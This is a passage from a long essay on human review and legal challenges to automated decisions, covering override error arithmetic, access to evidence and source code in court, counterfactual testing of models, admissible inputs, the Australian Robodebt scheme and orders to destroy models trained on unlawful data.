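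This reviewer is four times better than chance at finding errors. If she had picked 60 decisions at random, only about 6 would have been wrong. She still does harm because the system is usually right, and most of the decisions that look wrong to her are correct.

If she makes *n* overrides and a share *p* of them are right, she removes *pn* errors and adds (1 − *p*)*n*. The number of errors therefore changes by

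(1 − *p*)*n* − *pn* = (1 − 2*p*)*n*.

This is negative only if *p* is greater than one half, so if all errors are equally serious, overrides help only when more than half of them are right. The reviewer in the example is right in 40 per cent of her overrides, so she adds 0.2 × 60 = 12 errors.

However good the system is, the reviewer must be right in at least half of her overrides to avoid adding errors, and a better system makes this harder. If the provider cuts the system's errors from 100 to 50, a random override will be right only one time in twenty. A reviewer who is still four times better than chance will be right in 12 of her 60 overrides and wrong in 48, raising the number of errors from 50 to 86.

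Errors rarely all cost the same, however. Suppose that stopping an honest claimant's housing support does three times as much harm as paying a fraudulent claim. When the clerk lifts a suspension, she prevents three units of harm if she is right and causes one if she is wrong. The override is worth making if 3*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means that she needs to be right only more than a quarter of the time. When she suspends someone whom the system had cleared, the costs are the other way round, and she needs to be right more than three-quarters of the time. In general, if an override would prevent harm *H* when it is right and cause harm *C* when it is wrong, it helps only if

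*p* > *C* / (*H* + *C*).

The same 24 right and 36 wrong overrides can therefore do good or harm:

| What the 60 overrides do | Harm prevented by 24 right ones | Harm caused by 36 wrong ones | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any override, if all errors cost the same | 24 | 36 | 12 units worse |
| Lift suspensions, if a wrongful suspension costs three times as much | 72 | 36 | 36 units better |
| Impose suspensions, at the same costs | 24 | 108 | 84 units worse |

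On these figures, the office should let a clerk lift a suspension on her own judgment but require fresh evidence or a second signature before she imposes one. But the three-to-one ratio is a value judgment, so it should come from someone with a mandate to set it, not from each clerk.

Finding out which overrides were right is harder. The benefits office could investigate a random sample of the suspensions its clerks lifted. A lender cannot do the same for applicants its reviewers refused, because someone who never received a loan has no chance to repay it. The override rate is a poor substitute, because a reviewer who never disagrees with the system may be rubber-stamping its decisions, while one who often disagrees may be replacing good decisions with bad ones.

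The calculation also omits the good that reviewers can do by reporting recurring errors. A clerk who notices the duplicated wages in several files and reports the pattern could do more good than a year of mediocre overrides would, if someone with the power to change the software reads her report.

### The moral crumple zone

When a reviewed decision goes wrong, people naturally blame the reviewer, even if the reviewer had little control over the automated system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, compares such a person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Blaming that person protects the system and the organisation behind it.

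One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice at flying manually at high altitude, put the plane into a stall. They made serious mistakes, but Elish objects that public accounts concentrated on those mistakes and paid less attention to how automation had left the crew unprepared to take over.

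The benefits clerk could easily end up in the same position. Suppose a newspaper reports that an honest claimant lost her home after the suspension. The office can reply that an employee approved the suspension, and the provider can reply, much as SCHUFA and Workday did, that its software only produced a score. Both replies would be true, but they would put the blame on the clerk, who had six minutes and no information about the error rate.

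One way to judge whether the clerk is to blame is to ask what another competent clerk would have done with the same files, screen and deadline. If she would probably have approved the suspension too, replacing the first clerk would achieve nothing, and the responsibility lies with whoever set the workload and bought the model. But if most of the first clerk's colleagues would have opened the file and seen that the same wages appeared twice, the clerk is partly to blame, even if the system is bad.

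Article 26(2) of the AI Act should help, because it makes the deployer responsible for training and support. An office that gives its clerks too little time could be in breach even if a clerk signed every form. SB 947 also puts its penalties on the employer. However, neither law prevents an employer from quietly disciplining the reviewer, and requiring a person to approve each decision gives the employer someone to blame for it.

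### Reasons to keep a reviewer who does not improve accuracy

Suppose an audit finds that a reviewer fixes exactly as many errors as she creates. There is still a serious argument for keeping her:

1. An institution can wrong someone even when it reaches the correct decision, for instance by taking away her income without listening to her.
2. Listening, in the sense that matters here, requires someone who can understand her reasons, change the decision because of them and answer for the result.
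3. Only a person can do all of this.
4. So anyone who faces a serious decision should be able to reach a person with the power to change it.

European law gives this some support. *Better together*, an article on oversight under the AI Act, argues that the EU's Court of Justice, in SCHUFA and an earlier case on airline passenger data, linked human intervention to the fairness of automated decisions.

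A language model can read a claimant's letter and respond to an argument that no programmer foresaw, so openness to unexpected reasons no longer clearly separates people from software. A better reason to require a human reviewer is that a person can answer for the result. A tribunal can ask an official why she rejected the claimant's explanation, and her employer can discipline or dismiss her if she did so unfairly. A manager could answer for the system without reviewing any cases, but she could not say that she had considered the claimant's reasons.

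The argument is much weaker as a defence of routine review. A clerk who approves a suspension in a few minutes has not listened to anyone, and the claimant may not know that the clerk exists. Telling the claimant that a person reviewed her case may then do more harm than telling her that software decided it, because she might conclude that an appeal is pointless.

Review can also harm other people. If it raises the number of errors from 100 to 112, twelve more people receive a wrong decision so that everyone can have a reviewer. They could fairly say that they would rather have had the right decision. The respect that review expresses isn't a sufficient answer to them, since they have lost money or a job and most of the others never spoke to the reviewer.

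Both objections are much weaker if the institution offers a hearing to anyone who wants one. Reviewing all 1,000 decisions for six minutes each takes 100 hours. If 50 people ask for a hearing, each can have two hours in the same total time, and they can bring payslips and explanations that the system never had. The reviewer is then more likely to be right when she overrides the system, and she listens to the person concerned. For housing support, the hearing should come before the payments stop, because a claimant who wins three months later may already have lost their home.

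Some people will not request a hearing because they are afraid of the office, do not read the language well or assume they will lose. Reviewers may also be more sympathetic to people who resemble them, as the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were. An institution can reduce that risk by requiring reviewers to record the fact or reason behind each override, and by comparing overrides across groups of claimants.

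Green proposed that before a government agency uses an algorithm, it should have to produce evidence that its form of oversight works and submit that evidence to public review. Walter (2023) similarly argued for using human monitors only where someone has shown that they prevent harm in the case at hand. Requiring such evidence is the right standard for a reviewer whose job is to catch errors, but it does not quite fit one whose job is to hear people, because a hearing can be worth having even if it leaves the error rate unchanged. An institution can still check how long its hearings last, how often reviewers change a decision, and whether they consider what claimants bring.

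A claimant also has to know what to talk about. The benefits-office letter mentions only "a review of your circumstances", so even with two hours and a patient reviewer, she might explain her change of address and never mention her wages.

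## What evidence a challenger may obtain

The claimant could prepare for a hearing if the office told her more. Suppose it sends a second letter giving her score of 91, the threshold of 80, and the main factors, "inconsistent income and a recent change of address". This explains why the office decided as it did, but she still can't tell whether her income was inconsistent. To find out, she needs the payroll entries that the model used. Once she saw July's wages listed twice, she could point out the error at the hearing.

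*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) distinguishes evidence from explanation by who has control. An organisation chooses what to put in an explanation, whereas a person with evidence can choose what to check. She can verify the inputs, compare her treatment with that of similar people, or test how the system responds when a fact changes.

### Why explanations seldom overturn decisions

An absurd explanation can show that a model is wrong somewhere without showing that it is wrong about the person challenging it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, imagine a loan applicant who learns that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. The explanation comes from LIME, a common tool that feeds a model many slightly altered versions of an application and fits a simple linear formula to the results. If common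 sense is right that a larger loan shouldn't help, and the formula fits well enough, then the model gives a wrong probability for some application close to hers. Its probability for her own application may still be correct. Nearly every model is wrong somewhere, so the lender can accept her point and still refuse the loan.

A counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have been approved with €5,000 more income", has a similar weakness. If two almost identical applicants get different answers, any error may be in the other applicant's answer. The difference may also be justified, as when one applicant is 17 and the other 18.

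Some notation shows what would help her more. The lender holds recorded facts about her, *x̃*, and its model turns them into an estimated probability of repayment, *p̂*(*x̃*). It approves the loan if

*p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*,

where *τ* is the threshold it has chosen. By its own policy, it should have used the true facts *x* and the true probability *p*, and approved if *p*(*x*) > *τ*. She can therefore show that the recorded facts are false, or that the model's estimate is unreliable for someone like her. She may also know something relevant that was never an input, such as a signed contract for a better job.

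### Five ways a challenge can fail

Stewart classifies failed challenges by what the person lacked:

- **Opacity.** A company rejects an application and gives no reason.
- **Explanation without evidence.** A lender cites "insufficient credit history", but the applicant can't check whether its assessment is accurate.
- **Evidence without a forum.** A platform removes a post and tells its author when, but has no appeal process.
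- **A forum without standards.** An appeal exists, but no rule says what would make it succeed, so reviewers can decide as they like.
- **Standards without remedies.** A credit bureau admits an error and leaves the record unchanged.

Stewart argues that law and research have concentrated on opacity. The benefits office's second letter would remove that opacity but leave the claimant with an explanation she can't check. Giving her the payroll entries would help only if a tribunal read them and someone then corrected her score.

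### What a survey of 168 cases can show

To see whether access to evidence matters, Stewart collected 168 mostly American legal cases from 2012 to 2025 about automated decisions. "Access" ranged from seeing a system's full inputs and logic to seeing outputs or patterns from which challengers could infer something. A case counted as a success if it produced a judgment, a court order, a regulator's finding against the defendant or a settlement of at least $50,000.

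| | Succeeded | Failed | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full or partial access | 101 | 8 | 31 |
| No access | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Challengers with access won 101 of 109 resolved cases (93 per cent), while those without it won 1 of 11 (9 per cent). In the one success without access, California's unemployment agency reversed mass account lockouts after public and political pressure.

The gap does not show that access causes success, and Stewart says selection almost certainly explains some of it. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and judges may order disclosure more readily when a claim already looks strong. Selection alone could produce a large gap. In a hypothetical set of 200 claims, 100 are strong and win 90% of the time, and 100 are weak and win 10% of the time, with or without access to evidence. If 90 of the strong claimants and 10 of the weak ones obtain evidence, those with access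 win 82 of their 100 cases and those without it win 18.

The coding makes this problem worse. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system. Challengers with strong cases can usually do that, so the measure of access partly measures the strength of the case.

One researcher did all the coding. When he recoded 50 cases two weeks later, he gave the same answer about access in 47, but this consistency doesn't show that his answers were right. He seems to have miscoded at least one case, *People v. Wakefield*, a New York case about DNA software, which he lists as a success with full access. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) reports that the court let the evidence stand without disclosure of the source code because the defence could cross-examine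 the developer.

The group without access is also very small. One of Stewart's tables has 11 resolved cases without access, another has 13, and his list of individual cases has 14. In three of the losses, a court sent drivers for Uber or Lyft to private arbitration, so a lack of evidence may not have affected the result.

Finally, 48 cases were still pending. If all those with access failed and all those without it succeeded, the success rates would be 72 per cent with access (101 of 140) and 64 per cent without (18 of 28). That is very unlikely, but it shows how much of the gap depends on the pending cases.

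Access alone was not enough, since challengers who had it still lost eight cases. Six of those were suits against online platforms, and Stewart attributes these losses to Section 230, an American law that protects platforms from many claims over what their users post. Explanations did not seem to help. Challengers had a detailed explanation but no access in four cases and lost them all, though that is too few to establish much.

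Stewart's best argument for access is that a claim should fail because the evidence is against it, but a claimant who cannot obtain the evidence may lose a good claim before anyone considers it. This argument does not depend on the survey, and it would be sound even if access changed few results.

### What European law requires

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CK asked how the assessment worked, and Dun & Bradstreet resisted, partly because it considered the information a trade secret.

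The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. It tied the explanation to the right to contest the decision under Article 22, so an explanation too vague to support a challenge should not satisfy the law.

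A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against that of the person seeking access and decides how much that person may see. National law cannot exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision generally did. This helps the benefits-office claimant, because someone other than the software company would examine the material. As with Article 22, though, she would first have to show that the clerk's approval was not meaningful.

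Article 86 of the AI Act avoids that obstacle. When a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, including one for hiring, credit or benefits, someone significantly affected by the decision can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. She must consider the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, but she can ask even if a human made the final choice. However, she gets only an explanation, and the deployer giving it may know as little about the score as the banks in SCHUFA did.

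Its present status is uncertain. Article 86 is outside the chapter containing the high-risk duties that the EU postponed in 2026, so a claimant could argue that it has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk are in that chapter. A cautious claimant would rely on the GDPR until 2 December 2027. (The Dutch data protection regulator also issued a draft on explanation in 2026. A draft can indicate how the regulator reads the law, but it does not bind companies or courts.)

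### Source code in American courts

American courts have disagreed about whether a description of a method is an adequate substitute for the program itself, most clearly over TrueAllele, a program made by Cybergenetics. TrueAllele analyses samples that contain several people's DNA. It compares the probability of the sample if the suspect contributed to it with the probability if he did not, and prosecutors use the result as evidence. A defendant may accept the mathematics and still suspect that the code implements it incorrectly.

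In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), the defence wanted TrueAllele's code for a hearing on whether the program was reliable enough for an expert to testify about its results. The trial court ordered disclosure, but the California Court of Appeal reversed because the defence had not shown a specific need. According to Cen and colleagues, the court pointed to patents and published articles on the method, and to a defence declaration that showed a good understanding of it. Without access, the defence could not check the code for errors, but the court in effect expected it to explain why it needed the code before seeing any of it.

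A New Jersey appeals court reached the opposite result in *State v. Pickett* (2021). It held that it could not properly judge TrueAllele's reliability unless independent experts for the defence could review the code, so the court needed that review to decide whether to admit the evidence, just as the defendant needed it to challenge the evidence. Cybergenetics or law enforcement bodies had carried out 35 of the 36 validation studies, and the program's developer, Mark Perlin, had written six of the seven peer-reviewed ones. The version used in Pickett's case was newer than any version in the studies.

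The defence in *Pickett* had an example, unavailable in *Chubbs*, that helped show why the defendant needed access to the code. In a different defendant's case in 2016, a federal judge had ordered disclosure of the code for FST, another DNA program. Reviewers found that FST left out some of the less informative parts of the DNA. This omission could overstate the evidence of guilt, and nobody could have learned of it from the program's documentation.

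Cybergenetics had offered to let the defence expert read the code at the prosecutor's office, under video surveillance and taking only handwritten notes. The expert would have had to accept automatic liability of $1 million for a breach and carry $3 million of insurance. The court found that these terms made meaningful review impossible and ordered disclosure under a protective order, which limits what the recipients may do with the material.

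Most courts have followed *Chubbs*. Cen and colleagues found 24 cases in which the parties fought over TrueAllele's code, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21. The courts that refused applied several tests for scientific evidence, so the choice of test seems to matter little. All three courts that ordered disclosure had heard that independent review of similar software had revealed errors. Courts also allow secrecy outside DNA cases, as in *State v. Loomis* (2016), where the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a sentencing judge consider a risk score whose weights remained secret.

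These rulings require too much of someone who has never seen the program. However, source code would be of limited use to the benefits-office claimant. If the model learned from data, most of its behaviour depends on numerical weights rather than the source code, and even a program with no errors would give her the wrong score if it received the wrong wages. She would learn more by rerunning the program with her correct wages.

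### Testing a system with changed inputs

Stewart proposes that, within 30 days of an adverse decision, a person should have the right to submit up to 50 altered versions of her case to the same version of the model and see the scores. The organisation would not have to reveal how the model works. A counterfactual explanation also describes altered cases, but the organisation decides which facts to alter.

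In one example, a 58-year-old engineer called Maria applies for a senior job. The employer's software scores her 0.42, and she needs 0.60 to get through. She changes one thing at a time.

| Change to the application | Score | Reaches 0.60? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | No |
| Graduation year from 1991 to 2011 | 0.71 | Yes |
| Name from Maria Gonzalez to Michael Gordon | 0.58 | No |
| Older technologies replaced by newer ones | 0.69 | Yes |

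The results would entitle her to an appeal, at which the employer would have to justify the differences, but they would not prove discrimination. The technologies may reflect a real difference in skill. The new graduation year adds 0.29, but it contradicts the 25 years of experience she still claims, and the model may respond unpredictably to the contradiction. She should change both facts together. The name is the most troubling result, even though it leaves her below the threshold, because no employer has a good reason to add 0.16 for a name. But the new name changes both her apparent sex and her apparent ethnicity, so she would need another test to separate their effects.

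Testing gives a much firmer answer when someone corrects a false fact. If removing the duplicated wages lowers the claimant's score from 91 to 72, the office would not have suspended her under its own policy. As Freiesleben and colleagues point out, a decision-maker cannot reject this result without questioning its own model. If the score falls only to 84, the error is real but did not cause the suspension.

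A challenger can run this test only if she knows which values the model used, so Freiesleben and colleagues want people to receive those values too. They argue that the GDPR, which already lets her see her personal data, may also give her a right to test the model. Their argument is plausible after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where the court accepted an account of how changed data would alter the result. However, the court did not say that the person may choose the changes.

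### Whether equally accurate models agree

Even when all the facts about a claimant are correct, a different model might have decided in their favor. Developers make many choices when they train a model, some arbitrary, such as the random numbers that start the process. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

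Suppose a lender trains 100 such models and 60 would refuse an applicant while 40 would approve her. If approval is the correct answer, 60 models are wrong, and if refusal is correct, 40 are. Whatever the truth is, at least 40 per cent of them are wrong about her. In general, for a model drawn at random from the set,

P(wrong) ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse).

Freiesleben and colleagues derive this bound by assuming that the applicant's recorded facts are accurate. They conclude that she should learn how much the models disagree about her, because the lender has no good reason to trust the model it happened to choose.

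The bound can be zero even when the models are wrong, because all 100 may refuse her after learning the same mistake from the same data. A 60–40 split doesn't show that she should get the loan, and some disagreement is normal for people near the threshold. The split seems a good reason to give her a hearing and consider facts the models lacked, but a weak reason to reverse the decision automatically. Her legal right to this information is also weaker. Freiesleben and colleagues rely partly on the GDPR's preamble, which tells organisations to minimise the risk of errors, and no court appears to have read it as requiring a lender to train more models.

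### Gaming, privacy and cost

The most serious objection to letting people test a fraud model is that they could learn to game it. Stewart replies that 50 queries reveal very little about a complicated model, and that American fair-housing groups have tested landlords with matched pairs of applicants since 1968 without the gaming that critics predicted. But people can pool what they learn. If the benefits office suspends 500 claimants a month and each gets 50 queries, together they could make 25,000. Stewart accepts that fraud detection is different and would let only licensed representatives or regulators run the tests. That should suit the claimant, who only wants to know the effect of one correction.

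A company could also cheat by making its system recognise test queries and treat them more fairly than real applications, much as carmakers fitted software that detected emissions tests. Regulators would need to run unannounced tests of their own.

Privacy matters most when a challenger wants to compare herself with other people. Testing her own case reveals nobody else's data, which is a strong reason to start there. When comparison is necessary, a court can limit what the challenger receives. For example, Cen and colleagues report that OpenAI cited its users' privacy in a copyright case against it, and that in December 2025 the court ordered the company to produce 20 million anonymised chat logs.

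Claims about the cost of producing evidence need checking, because the organisation that makes them usually controls the system. Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud. When some of the accused sued its contractors, the agency proposed to produce the records by printing them screen by screen and scanning the pages. Opposing lawyers said one database query would be enough. The agency also estimated that checking its contractors' emails for privileged material would cost $1.5 million, and the court refused to accept this as a reason to withhold the emails.

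Testing would cost money, partly because old versions of a model would have to be kept working. Stewart expects few people to use the right, because American consumers dispute about 8 million credit reports a year, or one for every 25 people with credit. Each dispute costs $5 to $10. This comparison probably understates the cost of testing, since a credit bureau can investigate a dispute without running old software. Training 100 models to measure how much they disagree would cost more, though the lender could use the same set for every applicant.

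Cen and colleagues offer courts a way to weigh these objections. A judge would first ask whether the challenger can already prove her claim, and whether she could prove it even with everything the other side has. Access is worth considering only if the answers are no and yes. The judge would then compare the request with the least access that would let her reproduce the problem she complains of, and allow it if

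benefit of request / risk of request ≥ benefit of least access / risk of least access.

The company could still offer a substitute that served the same purpose, such as a test by a neutral expert. A judge would probably struggle to put reliable numbers into the ratio. Looking for a substitute seems more useful, because a company that worries about its code may not object to running the claimant's corrected wages through it.

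### Making the deployer prove its system

Another approach keeps trade secrets confidential but requires the deployer to show that its system works. Houston's school district used scores from a private company's software to decide which teachers to dismiss. The company would not disclose its code even to the district. An expert for the teachers saw far more of it than any teacher could, but still failed to reproduce the scores. Each score depended on everyone else's, so the district could not correct one without rerunning the whole analysis. In 2017 a federal judge declined to order disclosure of the secrets, reasoning that the proper remedy was to overturn such a policy. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

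This places responsibility on the district, which had decided to buy software that nobody could check. It also gives institutions a reason to test their systems. If a lack of evidence harms only the challenger, as it does where courts presume that computers work, an institution may be better off not looking for errors. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), disabled people in Idaho challenged the formula that had cut their Medicaid budgets. They asked for records of accuracy tests and learned that the state had never done any. The court ordered regular testing. Michigan's auditor eventually reviewed more than 22,000 of the MiDAS fraud findings and concluded that 93 per cent involved no fraud, a rate that no single claimant could have discovered.

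But proof that a system works in general is a poor substitute for evidence about a particular case. A model can be right about 98 claimants in 100 and still count one claimant's wages twice. The proof may also come mainly from the company that sells the system, as it did in *Pickett*. A fair rule would require the deployer to prove through independent tests that the system is sound, and to give all affected people the values the system used about them without their having to ask. They could then request tests with changed inputs, and could obtain the source code if there is reason to suspect the program itself.

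The benefits office could print the list of values on the back of its letter for almost nothing. The claimant would see the duplicated wages there, along with her postcode, which she cannot ask anyone to correct because it is accurate.

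## What information a system may use

The claimant can object to the use of her postcode only by arguing that the office should not have used it at all, which is a question of admissibility. The same question arises for every other input to the fraud model, because a score of 91 does not show whether the model based it on her wages or on data about her neighbours.

### Four grounds for excluding an input

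People may object to a system using a piece of information because they think it is irrelevant to the decision, unreliable, or unlawfully obtained, or because they think the law should bar it for a moral or social reason even if it predicts well. These objections call for different answers. If a claimant says her wage record is unreliable, the office can check it against her payslips and then use it. If a borrower complains that a lender penalised him for being old, showing that old people default more often doesn't answer his complaint, because it doesn't depend on the prediction being wrong.

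| Ground | Example | A rule in force |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | A lender considers which films an applicant watches | EU Consumer Credit Directive: lenders must use relevant information about a borrower's finances |
| Unreliable | A credit file includes a stranger's debts | US Fair Credit Reporting Act: a bureau must delete disputed items that it cannot verify |
| Unlawfully obtained or kept | A credit agency uses insolvency records after its right to hold them has ended | GDPR: people can demand the erasure of unlawfully processed data |
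| Barred although it predicts well | A lender charges unmarried applicants more | US Equal Credit Opportunity Act: lenders may not discriminate by marital status |

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) required member states to apply its rules from 20 November 2026. Under Article 18, a lender must use relevant and accurate information about someone's income, expenses and other financial circumstances to judge whether they can repay. The information must be necessary and proportionate to the loan, so a lender considering a €300 purchase has less reason to read someone's bank statements than one considering a €40,000 loan. A directive works through national law, so if a country passes that law late, a borrower there cannot normally rely on the directive against a private lender in the meantime.

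The AI Act divides responsibility for relevance between the provider and the deployer. Article 10 requires the data that a provider uses to train and test a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Article 26(4) requires the deployer to ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, but only to the extent that it controls them. If a payroll agency sends wage data straight to the provider's software, a benefits office that uses the software may say that it does not control those data. Both duties start to apply to benefits systems in December 2027.

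American credit law usefully puts the burden of proof on the credit bureau. When a consumer disputes an item in a credit report, the bureau normally has thirty days to investigate, and it must correct or delete anything inaccurate, incomplete or impossible to verify. Under the same statute, bureaus must remove most negative items after seven years and bankruptcies after ten, probably for reasons other than reliability. These time limits do not apply to reports used for loans of $150,000 or more, so Congress seems to have thought that old defaults still had some predictive value but decided to let people start again when less money was at stake.

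Information can also be accurate and useful but unlawfully held. Huertas (2026), in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, explains that SCHUFA, the German credit agency, used to keep records from the public insolvency register for up to three years, although the register deleted them after six months. The EU's Court of Justice held that SCHUFA could not justify this without properly balancing its interests against those of the people concerned. SCHUFA now keeps the records for six months. Article 5 of the AI Act restricts how facial images are collected. Since February 2025, it has prohibited AI systems that build face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security camera footage.

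The Equal Credit Opportunity Act excludes some information that may well be predictive. In *The Input Fallacy*, a study of American fair-lending law, Gillis (2022) gives the example of income from public assistance, which plausibly helps predict a borrower's future income but which a lender may not hold against her. A statistically sound scoring system may use age, provided it treats applicants aged 62 or over at least as favourably as younger ones. Gillis doubts that a lender using machine learning could ever show that its system does this, because nobody assigns the weights in advance. SCHUFA's new score, by contrast, openly includes the consumer's age.

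The Consumer Credit Directive also bars lenders from using especially sensitive data, such as health data, to assess whether someone can repay, and from using social networks as a source. It also bars insurers from using a cancer diagnosis for a policy linked to a consumer loan after a period set by national law, which cannot exceed fifteen years from the end of treatment. Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits social scoring, in which a score based on someone's behaviour or personality leads to bad treatment that is in an unrelated context or out of proportion to what the person did. A benefits office that cut housing support because of overdue library books would run a serious risk of breaching this ban.

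### Robodebt

Accurate data can still be worthless as evidence. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government ran a debt-recovery scheme that became known as Robodebt. According to the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), software took a benefit recipient's income from tax office records, spread it evenly over the period those records covered, and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. If the averaged figure was higher, the person owed a debt unless they explained the difference.

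Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefit with no income. The tax office correctly records A$26,000 for the year. The software divides this by 26 and attributes A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 for which she truthfully reported no income.

The size of the invented debt depends on the benefit rules. A simplified version might pay A$550 a fortnight, ignore the first A$150 of income and deduct 50 cents for each dollar above that. With no income she was entitled to the full A$550. With an income of A$1,000 she would have been entitled to

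550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$125.

The software therefore calculates an overpayment of A$425 a fortnight, or A$5,525 in total, when she owes nothing. Averaging also halves her income in the fortnights when she was working, but she claimed no benefit then, so that error doesn't offset the false overpayment.

Averaging would have given the right answer for someone who earned the same wage all year, but people who move on and off benefits have earnings that vary. Murphy (2021) said in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, an earlier judgment in the same case, that this flaw should have been obvious to the responsible officials and ministers. The flaw was perhaps so obvious that outsiders did not believe the benefits agency would use averaging. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who later reported to the royal commission on the scheme, recalls on Austaxpolicy that when he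 wrote about averaging in 2017, he thought the agency could not possibly be doing it.

### The Amato order

Deanna Amato's case ended the government's defence of averaging. Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019) argue her side but rely largely on facts that both parties had agreed. According to them, she received A$2,882.20 in student benefit for five fortnights in 2012. Six years later the department averaged her year's wages from a café and demanded A$2,924.28, plus a penalty. The debt alone was more than the department had ever paid her, because the calculation included a fortnight before her payments started.

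She did not reply, because the department had written to an old address and she had not answered its calls. The department took A$1,709.87 from her tax refund, and she did not learn of the debt until nearly five months later. It already held her own reports of what she had earned each fortnight, and it admitted leaving them out of its decision. It could also have demanded records from her employer, but did so only after she sued. Those records and her bank records showed that she owed nothing.

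The government conceded, and in November 2019 Justice Davies made orders that both sides had agreed to. The Canberra Times' *irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court* quotes the central finding that there was "no probative material before the decision-maker" to support the assumption of equal fortnightly earnings. Probative material is anything that tends to prove the fact in question. Without evidence of how Amato's earnings were spread over the year, the average had no weight at all as evidence, and nobody could properly have concluded from it that she owed the amount claimed. Because the government conceded, this reasoning was not tested in a contested hearing.

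Murphy's declaration in 2021 took the same approach for everyone in the class action. It made a debt decision invalid where the government had relied solely on averaged tax data, without evidence that the person had earned a steady income or other support for that assumption. Averaging might still have produced good evidence if, for example, an employer's letter said that the person worked the same 20 hours every week. The declaration also leaves the government free to use averages to decide whom to ask about their income, which seems reasonable. Robodebt went wrong because it treated people's failure to reply as confirmation of the average. Victoria Legal Aid argued that this unlawfully reversed the burden of proof, making people prove that they had been entitled to payments received years before.

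By the time it ended, the scheme had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each, and collected A$751 million. Beach found that the government continued it despite legal advice that it was unlawful and numerous tribunal decisions that rejected averaging. Each tribunal could decide only the case in front of it. In 2023 a royal commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The class action had settled in 2021 for about A$112 million, but evidence from the commission helped to reopen it, and in June 2026 Beach approved a new settlement with A$475 million in compensation.

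### A right to reasonable inferences

Amato could have inspected every figure the tax office held about her and found nothing to correct. The error in Robodebt was in what the department inferred from those figures. Data protection law gives people fairly strong rights over the data institutions collect about them, but much weaker control over the conclusions institutions draw from it. Wachter and Mittelstadt (2018) proposed to fill this gap in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*. They write that Facebook may be able to infer people's sexual orientation, political opinions and imminent suicide attempts, and that other companies have used Facebook data to decide who gets a loan.

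The right would cover "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, and those that are hard to verify but are used in important decisions. Before relying on one, an organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for this kind of decision, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. The person affected could later challenge an inference as unreasonable.

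Robodebt would have passed most of this test. Tax records are an acceptable source of information about income, and the benefit rules required fortnightly income. It would have failed on reliability, because an official would have had to show that recipients' earnings were steady, and they weren't. The claimant's postcode might be reliable enough if people in her district really do commit more benefit fraud, but the office would have to defend treating her as suspicious because of where she lives.

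The proposal depends heavily on who reads the explanation. A department that ignored its own legal advice would probably have written an explanation that satisfied itself. It would have helped more to make the department send the explanation to a regulator with the power to stop the scheme, or at least publish it so that someone like Whiteford could have checked in 2017 what the agency was doing. The proposal also leaves open the hardest question, which is what counts as "acceptable". Legislatures have to decide that, as the EU did when it ruled out social networks as a source for credit checks.

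The philosophical paper *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* makes a more basic objection by defending the principle that someone who obtains information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. This is plausible for conclusions that someone neither shares nor acts on. A landlord who sees his tenant's wedding ring and concludes that she is married has not wronged her. But if he then raises her rent because she is married, she has a complaint that does not rest on privacy. So the proposal is easier to defend as a limit on what institutions may decide than as a limit on what they may conclude.

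### Models trained on unlawful data

Deleting someone's record from a database doesn't remove what a model has already learned from that record. If a developer trained a fraud-detection model on records it had no right to hold, a regulator has to decide whether anyone may keep using the model.

The US Federal Trade Commission has sometimes ordered companies to destroy models as well as the data used to build them. It accused Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, of misleading users about face recognition and keeping their photos after they had closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the face-recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data its app had collected from children without their parents' consent.

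These orders are meant to stop a company from keeping the profit after it gives up the data. But they bind only the companies that agreed to them, and they fit small, specialised models best. If 2,000 records out of 10 million were unlawful, destroying the whole model would punish a minor breach heavily, and customers who relied on the model would lose it too. But if a rule spared every model with only a small share of unlawful data, developers would know how much they could safely take.

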